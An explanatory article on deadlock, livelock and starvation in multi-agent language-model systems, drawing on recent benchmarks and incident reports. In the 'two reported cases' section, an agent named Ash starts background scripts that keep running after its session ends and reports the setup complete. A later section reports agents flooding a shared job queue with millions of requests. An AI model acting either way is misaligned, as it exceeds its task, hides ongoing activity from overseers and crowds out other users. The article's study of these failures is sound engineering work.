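# Resource contention and goal conflict inside multi-component AI agent systems

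## The parts of an agent system and what they share

An AI agent system is software in which one or more large language models work on a task by choosing actions, carrying them out through tools and using the results to choose the next ones. The simplest systems run one model in one loop. Many people now run several agents at once. *R^3-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how models use a limited budget, cites usage figures showing that more than 10% of users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, manage at least three concurrent agents in a given week. Parts that run at the same time can interfere with each other, a problem computer scientists have studied for decades in operating systems and databases under the name of concurrency. Agent systems add two complications. Some parts are language models, whose outputs nobody can reliably predict, and some are safety checks, so events that happen in the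 wrong order can let a harmful action through.

### The components

A language model on its own only turns text into text. The scaffold is the ordinary program around it, which calls the model, runs the tools it selects and passes messages between the parts. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that they varied widely, offering from 0 to 37 tools, though seven rely mainly on the same simple loop, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. Rombaut counts both the program that runs the loop and the software that connects the model to its tools as scaffold, while *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the first the "harness" and only the second the "scaffold". A scaffold can be only a few lines long. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas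 Carlini ran 16 copies of the company's model with a short shell script that starts a new session whenever the last one ends.

A component is any part of the system that runs on its own. The planner splits a task into pieces and hands them out to workers. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) describes a planner-executor pattern in which the workers also report back, and the planner revises the plan and delegates again until the result is right. A subagent is a separate model session with its own instructions and history, and usually a narrower set of tools. The two roles can overlap. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) presents OpenDev, a coding agent whose planner is a subagent that can read files but not change them. This planner submits its plan to the user for approval.

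A tool process is an ordinary program that runs at a model's request, such as a test suite or a deployment script. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoAgent* that an agent can observe or change things outside its own text only through tool calls. This makes the tool call a natural place for a safety check.

Two kinds of check are relevant here, gates and monitors. A gate must approve an action before it can take effect. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes a developer toolkit in which a programmer can mark a tool as needing approval. When the model tries to call that tool, the run records an interruption instead of executing it, returns a saved state, and continues from that state once someone has approved or rejected the request. A monitor watches the running system and can interrupt it, but the system does not wait for it. The same code can play either role. The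 toolkit's input guardrails run alongside the model by default, so they act as monitors, and OpenAI warns that the model may already have run tools before a guardrail triggers. Changing one setting turns the guardrail into a gate by making the model wait for it.

### A release system

The example system releases new versions of a web service and has five components: a planner, a coding subagent, a reviewing subagent that serves as the gate, a monitor and a deployment tool. They share a repository lock, which a component must hold while it needs exclusive access to the code, and one test server, which handles one test run at a time. Suppose a user reports that the login page is broken.

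1. The planner reads the report and assigns three jobs: write a fix, review it, deploy it.
2. The coding subagent takes the repository lock, edits the files and saves the result as version 7. It runs the tests on the test server, then releases the server and the lock.
3. The reviewing subagent takes the lock so that the files stay as they are while it works. It reads version 7, runs its own tests on the test server, and records either an approval of version 7 or a list of objections.
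4. The deployment tool looks up the approval and puts version 7 on the live service.
5. The monitor reads the error logs throughout, and can halt a deployment or order a return to the previous version.

The scaffold carries the messages between them. The system has one rule: the deployment tool never deploys a version unless the reviewing subagent has approved that same version. The words "that same" carry the weight. An approval of version 7 gives no permission to deploy version 8, even if the two differ by a single character. (A system that deploys nothing keeps the rule perfectly, so its owners will also want some assurance that approved versions eventually go live.)

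Most parts of the example have close counterparts in working products. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature in which a lead session creates tasks on a shared list and teammates claim them. File locks stop two teammates from claiming the same task. Each agent has a mailbox, which is a file on disk. The user can also add a gate, a small program that runs when a teammate tries to mark a task complete and can block the change.

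### What the components share

The University of Alaska Fairbanks lecture notes *Introduction to Resource Contention* (2013) define a resource as something a process can obtain, use and then release. Resources differ in whether the system can take them back before the holder has finished. The textbook chapter *Deadlocks* contrasts memory, which an operating system can reclaim by moving a program's data to disk and restoring it later, with a CD recorder, where an interruption ruins the disc. Deadlock, in which components wait for each other forever, generally involves resources that, like the recorder, cannot be taken back safely. Agent systems contain both kinds of resource and several that fall in between.

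| Shared resource | What runs short | Can the system take it back from a holder? |
|---|---|---|
| Files and their locks | The right to make changes | Not safely in mid-edit, since half-finished changes stay behind |
| Test server | One test run at a time | Yes, but the run has to start again |
| Model slot | The number of agents that can work at once | Easily between model calls; in mid-call, the work of that call is lost |
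| Rate limit | Requests and tokens per minute | No, but the allowance refills |
| Token budget | Total text the models may process | Only the unspent part |
| Model server's cache | Memory for text already processed | Yes, at the price of processing the text again |
| Context window | Text a model can take in at once | Yes, by cutting or summarising, with some loss |
| Human approver | Time and attention | A person can switch to a more urgent question, but stays tired |

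Files are the most obvious shared resource, and locks alone do not prevent conflicts over them. Carlini's 16 agents claimed tasks by writing lock files into a common folder. This worked while there were many separate failing tests to fix. When the agents moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, which is in effect one giant task, each agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes. Carlini had to build a new test procedure that gave each agent different files to work on.

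Agents that run under one account share limited access to the model. *HiveMind* (Agyemang, Kponyo et al., 2026) lists requests and tokens per minute, simultaneous network connections, and the quota attached to the account's key among the things they compete for. Frameworks also cap the number of agents that can work at once. *AgentRM* (Jianshu She, 2026) collects complaints from users of six agent frameworks. In one case, subagents that had finished their work kept occupying slots for more than 11 minutes while user requests queued. *AgentRM* addresses this with a process that checks every five seconds for work that has hung for more than 30 seconds, retries it, and frees the slot if the retry fails. In the largest simulated workload, this cut the number of stuck turns from 29 to 7 (the abstract gives zero, but the results for that workload don't support that figure). Taking a slot back can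 also waste work. According to *HiveMind*, an agent that loses a model call partway through a session typically cannot recover, because it has already used tokens and changed files, and a restart discards its accumulated context.

A model server caches the intermediate results for text it has already processed, so that it does not have to process an agent's whole history again at every step. These results take up memory shared by all the agents on the server, and they grow with each agent's history. *CONCUR* (2026) describes how paused agents (for instance, those waiting for a tool) lose their cached results when this memory runs out, and the server has to recompute them when the agents resume. *Contexture* (2026) reports that once the cache is full, adding sessions no longer raises the rate at which sessions finish. It also points out that the scaffold can shorten an agent's history but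 has no information about how full the server is, while the server has that information but cannot shorten the history.

A token budget is clearly a shared resource, since tokens that one component uses are gone for the rest. *R^3-Bench* gave models six problems at a time under a single budget. When the budget was very tight, models missed problems that a well-planned run would have attempted, most often because they had used the tokens on other problems. The context window is a less clear case because it belongs to one agent and no other agent can rewrite it, but tool outputs, subagents' reports and warnings from a monitor all compete for space in it. For this reason, Carlini had to keep test programs from printing thousands of useless bytes.

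The human approver may be the easiest resource to overlook. In Anthropic's agent teams, permission requests from all teammates appear in the lead session, where one person answers them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who receive many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. The best figures come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands when they appeared early in a session and about 5% when they appeared after 50 or more other requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing the requests with an automated check, but neither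 fact easily explains the decline within sessions. Attention also seems to depend on what people are asked to approve, since Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of plans.

### Interleaving

Components that run at the same time still produce a sequence of events, and the order of those events can decide the outcome. An interleaving is one possible order. Suppose the planner and the coding subagent both update the same release notes, without taking the lock. Each of them reads the file, works out a change and writes the file back. Each component's own three steps stay in order, but the two sets can mix freely. There are six places in the combined sequence, and choosing which three belong to the planner fixes everything else, so the number of interleavings is

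6! / (3! × 3!) = 20.

Only two of the 20 interleavings preserve both changes, because one component must finish before the other starts. In the other 18, both components read the old file before either has written, and whichever writes last overwrites the other's change. Temple University's *Interleaving, Determinate Computations, Bernstein Conditions, Precedence Graphs* describes the same fault in a bank account. One process deposits $100 and another deposits $1,000 in an account that holds $1,000, and in one interleaving the balance ends at $1,100 instead of $2,100.

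*Introduction to Concurrency* gives 1,680 interleavings for three components with three steps each, and 369,600 for four. A test run tries only one of them. The usual approach, described in notes from Loyola Marymount University, is to assume that each step may take any finite amount of time and to require the program to be correct in every order. A lock helps by reducing the number of possible orders. If each component must hold the lock from its read to its write, only the two harmless interleavings remain of the 20 for two components.

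These orders are not equally likely, and language models make the harmful ones more likely. An ordinary program may take only a few milliseconds between reading a value and writing a result based on it, so another component seldom acts in that gap. In an agent, the gap includes a model call. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts a model's reasoning at seconds to minutes and a tool's execution at milliseconds. If a model call takes one minute and a file write takes ten milliseconds, 6,000 writes could happen between the agent's read and its own write. In the paper's example, one agent reads a file of helper functions and starts composing code that uses them. Meanwhile, a second agent renames one of the functions. The first agent then saves code that calls the old name, which breaks the program even though each agent did its own job correctly.

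The outdated value also tends to persist. Lyu and colleagues note that whatever an agent has read stays unchanged in its context, so the agent keeps using it until the scaffold triggers a new read or notifies the agent of the change. An approval, like the write in these examples, depends on something read earlier. The files may have changed since the reviewer read them, which makes the approval a stale check.

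### Contention and goal conflict

On April 15, 2026, Agyemang and colleagues started 11 coding agents at once on a single account. Three failed because of dropped connections or a server error, each after using about 45,000 tokens. The service had enough capacity to handle all 11 in turn, and the researchers conclude that starting the agents five seconds apart would have prevented all three failures. This is contention, in which the components' goals are compatible and some better schedule would satisfy them all. The five-second figure deserves some caution. When the researchers replayed the incident on a simulated server that also dropped some requests at random, limiting the number of simultaneous requests still left 81.8% of agents failing, and automatic retries mattered most. A better schedule therefore has to cover what happens after a failed request as well as which agent goes first.

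A component's goal here is whatever its instructions or code direct it to bring about or preserve. Two goals conflict when no schedule would allow the system to meet both. If the coding subagent and the reviewing subagent both need the test server at noon, that is contention, because one can go first and both will finish. If the planner's instructions require every fix to be live within an hour, and the reviewing subagent's instructions forbid approval until the tests have run for a full day, the goals conflict. As long as fixes need approval before they go live, the system cannot follow both instructions, even with a second test server, a larger token budget or a different order of work.

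Whether a problem is resource contention or goal conflict depends on what one treats as fixed. If two tasks need 60,000 tokens each, their goals conflict under a fixed budget of 100,000, because no way of dividing it lets both finish. Raising the budget to 120,000 removes the conflict. An operator looking at a stalled release may not be able to tell at first which kind of problem it is, because the log shows requests and refusals in both cases. Contention calls for a change to the scheduler or the locks, while a conflict needs someone with the authority to decide which goal takes priority or to pay for a larger budget.

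## Deadlock and livelock

Most contention ends by itself, as when one component finishes with the test server and the next in the queue gets its turn. A deadlock does not, because every component that could free a resource is waiting for another resource. One small, sensible change can deadlock the release system.

Suppose the test server is often busy, so someone tells the reviewing subagent to reserve the server before it takes the repository lock. That way it does not block the coding subagent while it queues. The coding subagent still takes the lock first. One afternoon, the following happens:

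1. The coding subagent takes the repository lock and starts to write version 8.
2. The reviewing subagent, which has yet to review version 7, reserves the test server.
3. The coding subagent finishes writing and asks for the test server. The reviewing subagent has it, so the coding subagent waits.
4. The reviewing subagent asks for the repository lock. The coding subagent has it, so the reviewing subagent waits.

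A deadlock occurs if the reviewing subagent reserves the server after the coding subagent takes the lock but before the coding subagent requests the server. That gap lasts as long as a language model takes to write the fix. Each subagent then holds what the other needs, and neither will release it first. The system still follows its one rule, but only because it no longer deploys anything.

### The four conditions and the wait-for graph

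In 1971, Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani published four conditions that must all hold before a deadlock can occur. Lecture notes from the University of Virginia list them under their usual name, the Coffman conditions:

- Mutual exclusion: a component that is using a resource can shut others out. Only one subagent at a time can have the lock or the server.
- Hold and wait: a component can keep one resource while it waits for another.
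- No preemption: no component can take a resource from another by force. The scaffold does not seize the lock in mid-edit.
- Circular wait: a component can end up waiting for a resource whose holder is waiting, directly or through others, for something the first component has.

These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. The altered release system meets all four every day, but on most days it avoids deadlock because one subagent gets both resources before the other requests either. The conditions are useful in practice because a designer can prevent deadlock by ruling out any one of them.

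A wait-for graph shows whether a deadlock has happened. It has a node for each component and an arrow from each waiting component to the one it is waiting for. In the example, one arrow runs from the coding subagent to the reviewing subagent and another runs back. If there is only one unit of each resource, a deadlock exists exactly when the arrows form a cycle. The program that allocates the resources can maintain this graph and check it for cycles at every request. *SyncPlan* (2026) applies the method to language-model agents whose plans contain explicit steps for waiting on one another. Its execution program checks for cycles at every frame and has the coordinator write a new plan when it finds one.

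Finding the cycle is easier than breaking it. According to the University of Virginia notes, there is often no attractive way out. Taking a resource away from its holder breaks the deadlock but also removes the protection that the lock provided. Rewinding a component to an earlier state works only if the necessary records exist and the component has done nothing irreversible. The remaining option is to kill one of the components, which does little harm if it is a small program but much more if it is an agent that has built up an hour of context.

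### Acquiring resources in a fixed order

Preventing deadlock is simpler. A designer can number the shared resources, say 1 for the repository lock and 2 for the test server, and allow a component to request only resources numbered higher than any it already holds.

No cycle can form under this rule. If one did, some member would hold r, the highest-numbered resource that any member of the cycle is waiting for. That member would also be waiting for a resource, which by the rule must have a higher number than r. This is impossible because r is the highest.

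In the original release system, both subagents took the lock before the server, so they could not deadlock over the two. The well-meant change broke this order. The drawback of restoring it is that the reviewing subagent must again hold the lock while it waits for the server.

The proof holds however capable the components are and however long they take, provided they all obey the rule and the numbering covers everything they can wait for. A language model might ignore a rule in its instructions, but it can only get a lock through the scaffold. The scaffold can reject any request that comes out of order, which makes deadlock over the numbered resources impossible whatever the model does.

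The Banker's algorithm is more flexible. It grants a request only if every component could still finish afterwards, even if each asked for its maximum. Components must declare that maximum in advance, but a coding agent seldom knows at the start which files it will need. The Virginia notes report no known use of the algorithm in modern software.

### Waiting for slots and messages

Deadlock is a familiar risk to designers of systems with locks. Two other forms are easier to miss because they don't involve a lock.

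A scaffold that limits how many agents can run at once can deadlock if parent agents keep their slots while they wait for their children's results. When waiting parents fill every slot, their children cannot start, so no slot ever becomes free. With four slots and three parents, the system still runs because the children can take turns in the fourth slot. If four parents start together and each then starts a child, the system stops permanently. A team that never tests with more than three requests at a time will not see the problem.

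When a resource has several interchangeable units, a cycle in the wait-for graph does not always mean deadlock. There is a deadlock only if the holders of all the units are stuck. For example, when three parents hold three of the four slots, the first parent may be waiting for its child while the child waits for any of the slots, including the one its parent holds. This cycle is harmless as long as another child is working in the fourth slot, because that child will finish and free the slot.

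In She's design, user-facing turns and subagents share a limited set of slots, so the conditions for slot deadlock are present in realistic systems. But the complaints She collected describe a different fault, in which subagents kept their slots after finishing. The concern about slot deadlock is based on arithmetic rather than incident reports.

One remedy is for a parent to give up its slot while it waits, which removes the hold-and-wait condition. The parent may then have to queue again when its child finishes, and the model server may have to reprocess its history. Another remedy is to keep separate slots for parents and children, which applies the numbering rule with parents' slots as resource 1 and children's as resource 2. If children can start children of their own, each level needs its own slots, and the scaffold has to limit the depth.

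Messages can cause a deadlock too. Suppose the planner calls the coding subagent and waits for its final report. The coding subagent discovers that the fix requires a change to the user database, asks the planner for approval and waits for the answer. The planner reads new messages only between steps, and its current step will not end until the report arrives. Numbering the resources does not help here, because each component is waiting for a message from the other rather than for a resource the other holds.

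*Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) treats deadlock between agents as worse than a program that never halts, because the agents lack the information they would need to avoid it. In SPELL, the system it presents, any incoming message wakes a sleeping agent, even one that is waiting for its children to finish. If each agent in a circle messages the next and then sleeps until it gets an answer, the last message sent reaches an agent that is already asleep and wakes it, which breaks the circle. The woken agent may still not answer, but it has the chance to. The rule also has to cover a message that arrives just before the receiver falls asleep, since a gap of that kind deadlocked software aboard NASA's Deep Space 1 probe in 1999. The guarantee applies only to agents, so ordinary program threads in SPELL can still wait for one another forever.

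### Dining philosophers

The most direct measurements of deadlock among language models use the dining philosophers problem, a puzzle associated with the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. Five philosophers sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and a philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up their left fork at the same time, each waits for a neighbour and nobody eats.

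In *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026), five copies of one model play the dining philosophers. At each step, a copy sees who holds its two forks and how many meals it has had, then chooses to grab the left fork, grab the right fork, release or wait. A copy that gets both forks eats automatically and returns them. In simultaneous mode, all five choose before seeing one another's choices. In sequential mode, they act one at a time, and each sees the result of the previous move. A run lasts at most 30 steps. In the basic comparison, the prompt states the goal but gives no rule for sharing, and the copies cannot exchange messages.

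| Player | Runs per mode | Deadlock rate, simultaneous (95% interval) | Deadlock rate, sequential (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25.0% (11.2–46.9) | 0% (0–16.1) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55.0% (34.2–74.2) | 60.0% (38.7–78.1) |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70.0% (48.1–85.5) | 25.0% (11.2–46.9) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 76.7% (59.1–88.2) | 0% (0–11.4) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90.0% (74.4–96.5) | 0% (0–11.4) |
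| Random legal moves | 30 | 13.3% (5.3–29.7) | 0% (0–11.4) |

With so few runs, the order of the models means little, and GPT-5.2 may be no worse than random play. The other four did clearly worse than random in simultaneous mode, probably because identical copies with nearly identical information tend to make the same choice. If they all grab left, they deadlock after one step. Random players rarely all make the same choice, and taking turns removes the problem for most models because each copy sees the table in a different state.

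In these figures, "deadlock" means either that every fork is taken and nobody has two, or that the run timed out, reaching its last step before everyone had the required number of meals. Even the first is not quite a deadlock by a strict definition, since any philosopher could release a fork at the next step. Timeouts explain Claude's odd result in sequential mode. Claude chose to wait in about 36% of its moves, against 11% for Gemini, and its failed runs ended in long standoffs without a circular wait.

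Hasan and BusiReddyGari then kept the worst performer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in simultaneous mode and changed one thing at a time, starting with the prompt. They ran each new version 20 times. Leaving out the goal produced deadlock in every run. Asking each copy to think about what the others would do cut the deadlock rate from 90% to 5%. The rate fell to 0% when the prompt asked the copies to vary their timing at random, and also when it told even-numbered philosophers to take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left.

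The even-odd rule is equivalent to a fixed order of acquisition. With five philosophers, the forks can be numbered so that everyone who follows the rule picks up the lower-numbered fork first, and the proof above then applies. Random timing makes deadlock rare but doesn't rule it out, and 20 runs without a deadlock are compatible with a true rate of up to 16%. It was also slow, with the philosophers eating a combined 0.275 meals per step, compared with 0.733 under the even-odd rule.

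Messages helped only when the copies exchanged several rounds. One round before each move left the rate at 86.7% in 30 runs, which is indistinguishable from the rate without messages. Three rounds brought it to 0% in 20 runs, and five rounds to 5%. In a single round, all the copies announce their plans at once, so none can react to the others. Three rounds leave time to settle which copy goes first, although the copies then did what they had announced only 76.2% of the time. The negotiation required four to five times as many model calls. Showing the copies the last three or five steps of the game, without messages, made no detectable difference.

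With ten philosophers, the deadlock rate fell to 10% for Gemini and 16.7% for Llama, and random play never deadlocked. The only possible cycle around a table includes every philosopher, so each additional philosopher makes it less likely. This decline does not necessarily apply to agent systems, where any two components that share two resources can form a cycle, and adding agents usually adds such pairs.

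These models all date from 2025. *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested newer ones, though stronger models have come out since. Each model played 30 runs with five philosophers. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 deadlocked in 10% of runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30% and GPT-5.4 in 53.3%. These figures do not show whether models have improved, because the game also changed. Philosophers took turns in a shuffled order, each run had only five rounds, and timeouts no longer counted. Still, GPT-5.4 deadlocked in more than half of its runs even though its copies acted one at a time.

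Models seem to do much better when they write a rule than when they improvise without one. In *TraceFix* (2026), which combines models with automatic checking, a model wrote a correct ordered protocol for seven philosophers on its first attempt. This fits the *DPBench* results, in which one extra paragraph of instructions was enough. For a real system, these results suggest settling the order at design time and having the scaffold enforce it, so that the order doesn't depend on what several copies of a model choose at the same moment.

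### Livelock

A time limit on how long each subagent waits can end the deadlock in the release system, but it can also lead to a livelock, in which components keep acting but the task makes no progress. Suppose both subagents release what they hold after waiting for one minute, pause for ten seconds and start again. If they stay in step, the coding subagent takes the lock again, the reviewing subagent reserves the server again, and a minute later both give up again. Pauses of random length would usually break the pattern.

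When a system deadlocks, an operator sees log entries and token use stop, and the wait-for graph shows a persistent cycle. A livelocked system looks busy and healthy because it still answers status checks, writes to the log and spends money, and any cycle in the graph disappears before the operator notices it.

Checking only for deadlock can therefore make a system look much better than it is. In the newer philosopher experiments by Hasan and BusiReddyGari, Mistral-Small 24B deadlocked in 16.7% of its runs, fewer than GPT-5.4, but its philosophers ate no meals in any of the 30 runs. They were rarely idle, using the "think" action, which does nothing, in only 6% of their moves. The scoring formula gave a full point for avoiding deadlock and at most half a point for meals, so Mistral-Small scored 0.827, close to the best model's 0.866.

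Missing information can cause a livelock as easily as a clash over resources can. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) describes a task in which agents had to compile the game Doom for a simulated processor. The division of labour omitted a dependency, so the agent that built the program never received the simulator's memory layout. It kept adjusting settings unrelated to the fault, while a second agent kept requesting and running new builds. The paper calls this a "local deadlock", but both agents were active throughout, so it was a livelock by the definitions used here. Lock ordering or timeouts would not have helped, because the building agent still would not have had the memory layout it needed.

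Repeated exchanges between subagents are a livelock when nothing in them moves steadily towards an end. The coding and reviewing subagents are not in a livelock if they pass a fix back and forth ten times and improve it each round. If every round settles at least one objection and nobody may add new ones, a list of n objections is empty after at most n rounds. A real reviewer cannot work under that restriction, because a new version can contain new faults and the reviewer has to be free to object to them. The number of rounds therefore has no built-in limit, and no finite stretch of the log is enough to prove a livelock, since the next round might succeed.

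Scaffolds rely on rough checks to detect livelock. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four: a fixed maximum number of steps, a search for exact repeats among recent actions and their results, a measure of similarity between consecutive actions, and a task-specific measure of progress. The fixed maximum cuts off long but useful work. Exact matching misses repeated requests that the model has reworded, and a similarity check may flag an agent that properly reruns the tests after each edit. Measuring progress comes closest to the definition of livelock, but someone has to choose the measure, such as the number of failing tests.

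### Two reported cases

In the best-known report of a livelock between agents, a company called GetOnStack ran four agents that researched market data. According to ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), one agent asked another for help, the other asked for clarification in return, and they continued for 11 days before anyone noticed, leading to a $47,000 bill.

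Later accounts of the incident include details that the evidence doesn't support. In *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) describe it as a workflow where a verifying step always sends the work back to an analysing step, and they include source code. The post they cite, Anhaia's *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, does not contain that code. Anhaia also notes that the first-hand account mentions only "four LangChain agents", and that the analysing and verifying roles come from a later article. The $47,000 figure is also doubtful. The weekly costs in ZenML's summary ($127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400) add up to only $25,658, and the company was promoting a product that would prevent such bills. It is plausible that two agents questioned each other for days at considerable expense, but the evidence for the exact sum and the agents' roles is weak.

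The other case comes from *Agents of Chaos*, in which Shapira, Wendler and colleagues deliberately tried to trap agents in loops. They told two agents, Ash and Flux, to reply to each other's messages with their thoughts and a further question. The February 2026 version reported that the exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. The later web version gives a duration of about one hour, after which the agents stopped the scheduled jobs that kept the exchange going. It is debatable whether this was a livelock, because the agents had been told to keep talking with no end point, and they designed a protocol for working together along the way.

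The researchers in the same study got the idea for the experiment from an earlier incident, in which an owner saw two agents in what looked like an endless exchange, panicked and shut one of them down. In fact, a person had been prompting them every few messages. Even someone watching closely can mistake an ordinary conversation for a runaway loop. In another attempt, a researcher asked Ash to keep a timestamp in a file up to date and watch whether it went stale. Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. Ash's conversation ended normally, so a test of the agent alone would have missed the scripts that were still running.

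### Why a limit on each agent can miss the loop

Most agent frameworks let developers cap the number of steps an agent may take, but the count usually restarts with each call to the agent. Suppose the cap is 25 steps, the coding subagent needs six to revise a fix, and the reviewing subagent needs four to reject it. Each round takes ten steps in total, but neither subagent comes near its cap, and the two can repeat the exchange indefinitely because nothing counts the rounds.

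Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, describe this as a question of coverage, because a limit on an inner call does not bound an outer loop that keeps making the call. They searched the code of 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 loops in 47 projects that could repeat costly actions without any effective limit. Fourteen of these were conversations between agents with no cap on turns, and 17 were uncapped retries. The study did not observe any of the 68 loops running indefinitely. It also left out agents that make no progress for reasons not visible in the code, such as the two that tried to compile Doom. The count is therefore weak evidence of how common livelock is in practice.

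Some projects have a limit that covers the loop, but it never takes effect. Chen and colleagues found an open-source project in which the counter of subagent failures reset to zero whenever the program wrapped the subagent again, a bug the maintainers have since fixed. In another project, the program could never reach the check on the number of steps.

Even when limits on individual agents work, they can allow too many steps in total. If a planner may take 25 steps, each step may call a subagent with its own 25-step limit, and each of that subagent's steps may call another, the third level alone can take 25 × 25 × 25 = 15,625 steps without any agent exceeding its limit.

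The remedy is for the scaffold to give each task a single counter or budget, shared by every component that works on the task, however often control passes between them. Anhaia estimates that a cap of $50 per conversation would have stopped the $47,000 loop in its first week. By ZenML's figures, that week cost only $127 and may have been ordinary use, so a cap that low might also have stopped legitimate work.

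Designers must also decide what happens when a task reaches its limit. In the release system, the fix must stay unapproved, because running out of rounds doesn't show that it is safe. The scaffold must also release any resources the stopped components held. If it shuts down the coding subagent but leaves the repository lock in place, every other component that needs the lock will wait for a subagent that no longer exists.

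## Starvation and priority inversion

A component can wait forever even when every other component is working normally. In the release system, suppose version 7 is live and producing errors, and the monitor needs the repository lock to bring back version 6. The developer thought of monitoring as background work, so the scaffold offers a free lock to any waiting subagent before it offers it to the monitor. The following then happens:

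1. The coding subagent holds the lock while it writes version 8. The reviewing subagent and the monitor wait.
2. The coding subagent releases the lock, and the reviewing subagent gets it. The coding subagent soon asks for it again, to write version 9.
3. The reviewing subagent releases the lock, and the coding subagent gets it. The reviewing subagent soon asks for it again, because it has a backlog of versions to check.

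Steps 2 and 3 repeat as long as there is work. A subagent is always waiting when the lock becomes free, so the monitor never gets it. This is starvation, in which one component waits indefinitely while others keep getting turns. It is not deadlock, because every holder finishes and releases the lock, and the wait-for graph never contains a cycle. Nor is it livelock, because new versions keep appearing. The system follows its one rule, to deploy nothing without approval, but version 7 keeps failing on the live service.

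Real designs could easily give a monitor low priority. She's scheduler, for example, has three queues, and the lowest is for maintenance, logging and periodic tasks, a category that fits most monitors.

### Bounded waiting and fair scheduling

The weakest useful guarantee is that every component that keeps asking will eventually get a turn. Many proofs about concurrent programs assume this, so the scheduler has to ensure it, but it doesn't limit how long a component waits. Bounded waiting is stronger because it also puts a fixed limit on how many turns the others can take before a waiting component gets its own. A first-come, first-served queue provides this, since a monitor that joins behind four subagents waits for at most four turns. Random selection doesn't provide bounded waiting. If the scaffold picks at random among three waiting components, the monitor will almost certainly get a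 turn at some point, but it has a 1.7% chance, or (2/3)^10, of losing ten draws in a row, and no number of draws guarantees it a turn.

Bounded waiting limits the number of turns a component waits, not the number of minutes. Four file writes take a few milliseconds, while four ten-minute coding sessions would delay the monitor by 40 minutes. Limiting the wait in minutes also requires limiting the length of each turn.

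Fair scheduling aims to give each component an equal share of the capacity over time, or a share in proportion to an agreed weight. *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (Lee, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines this for agents that share model servers. An agent's slowdown is the time its model calls take, including time in queues, divided by the time they would take if the agent had a server to itself. Suppose two agents share one server, and one agent's work takes 60 seconds instead of the 10 it would take alone. Its slowdown is 6, but some of that is unavoidable because an equal split entitles each agent to only half the server. The agent was therefore entitled to 30 seconds of service and received 10, so its normalised slowdown is 30 / 10 = 3. A value of 1 means the agent got its fair share, and a higher value means it got less.

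A fair share may still be too little for a monitor. If 30 agents share one server equally, a check that needs 10 seconds of service takes 300 seconds, yet its normalised slowdown is 1, which counts as fair. An operator would usually prefer to let the monitor go first, even though that is unfair to the other agents.

### An experiment with a job queue

Agents can also crowd one another out without any scheduler ranking them. In an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. When they had no other way to coordinate, they set up background scripts that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

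A simple model shows how this can happen even if no agent wants to harm the others. Assume that a free place goes to whichever request arrives next, so an agent's chance of getting it equals its share of the requests. Ten agents that each ask once a second have a 10% chance each. If one of them starts asking 30 times a second, it sends 30 of every 39 requests and its chance rises to 77%, while each of the others drops to 2.6%. Once all ten ask 30 times a second, each is back at 10%, with 30 times the traffic. An agent that then returns to one request a second has a 0.4% chance, so none has a reason to slow down alone.

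Copies of one model may reach this state quickly because they tend to make the same choice at the same time, like the dining philosophers. In an early version of another experiment by Anthropic, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for a new code branch.

The harm from the polling is hard to judge because Anthropic does not report how the 117 jobs were divided among the agents, or how many the system would have accepted without the polling. If requests and jobs shared the same bandwidth, the polling reduced the number of jobs accepted, but if the system could not have accepted more than 117 anyway, it only wasted requests.

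Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents can agree on protocols, but notes that this depends on the agents' prompts and on how willing the model is to cooperate. A scaffold can instead remove the incentive to ask repeatedly by having each component register once, numbering the requests, and notifying each component when its turn comes.

### Quotas, ageing and reserved capacity

A quota limits how much each component can take. Suppose a model service handles 60 calls a minute and each subagent may make ten. Five subagents use at most 50, which leaves at least ten for the monitor. A sixth could use up those ten without any subagent exceeding its quota. Quotas therefore protect the monitor only if the other components' quotas add up to less than the capacity. As with step limits, a quota has to cover an agent together with any subagents it starts.

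A quota can also stop the monitor. Agyemang and colleagues' proxy gives each agent a token ceiling, warns it at 85%, and at 100% saves its state and stops it. A monitor under the same rule would stop partway through the day, so it needs a separate allowance. Many products may have no such limits. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared coding agents with operating systems and found no counterpart for any of the six resource-accounting mechanisms on their list, including quotas. They based most of their findings on analysis of documentation and design rather than experiments.

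Ageing raises a request's priority the longer it waits. Suppose a subagent's request starts five points above the monitor's, and every waiting request gains one point per 30 seconds. A subagent request made more than 150 seconds after the monitor's can never overtake it, because both gain points at the same rate. Ageing limits which requests can go ahead of the monitor's, but not how long each of them takes. Agyemang and colleagues' queue instead sorts tasks by priority, then by estimated cost, and uses age only to break ties, so a steady supply of urgent tasks can hold back a minor one forever.

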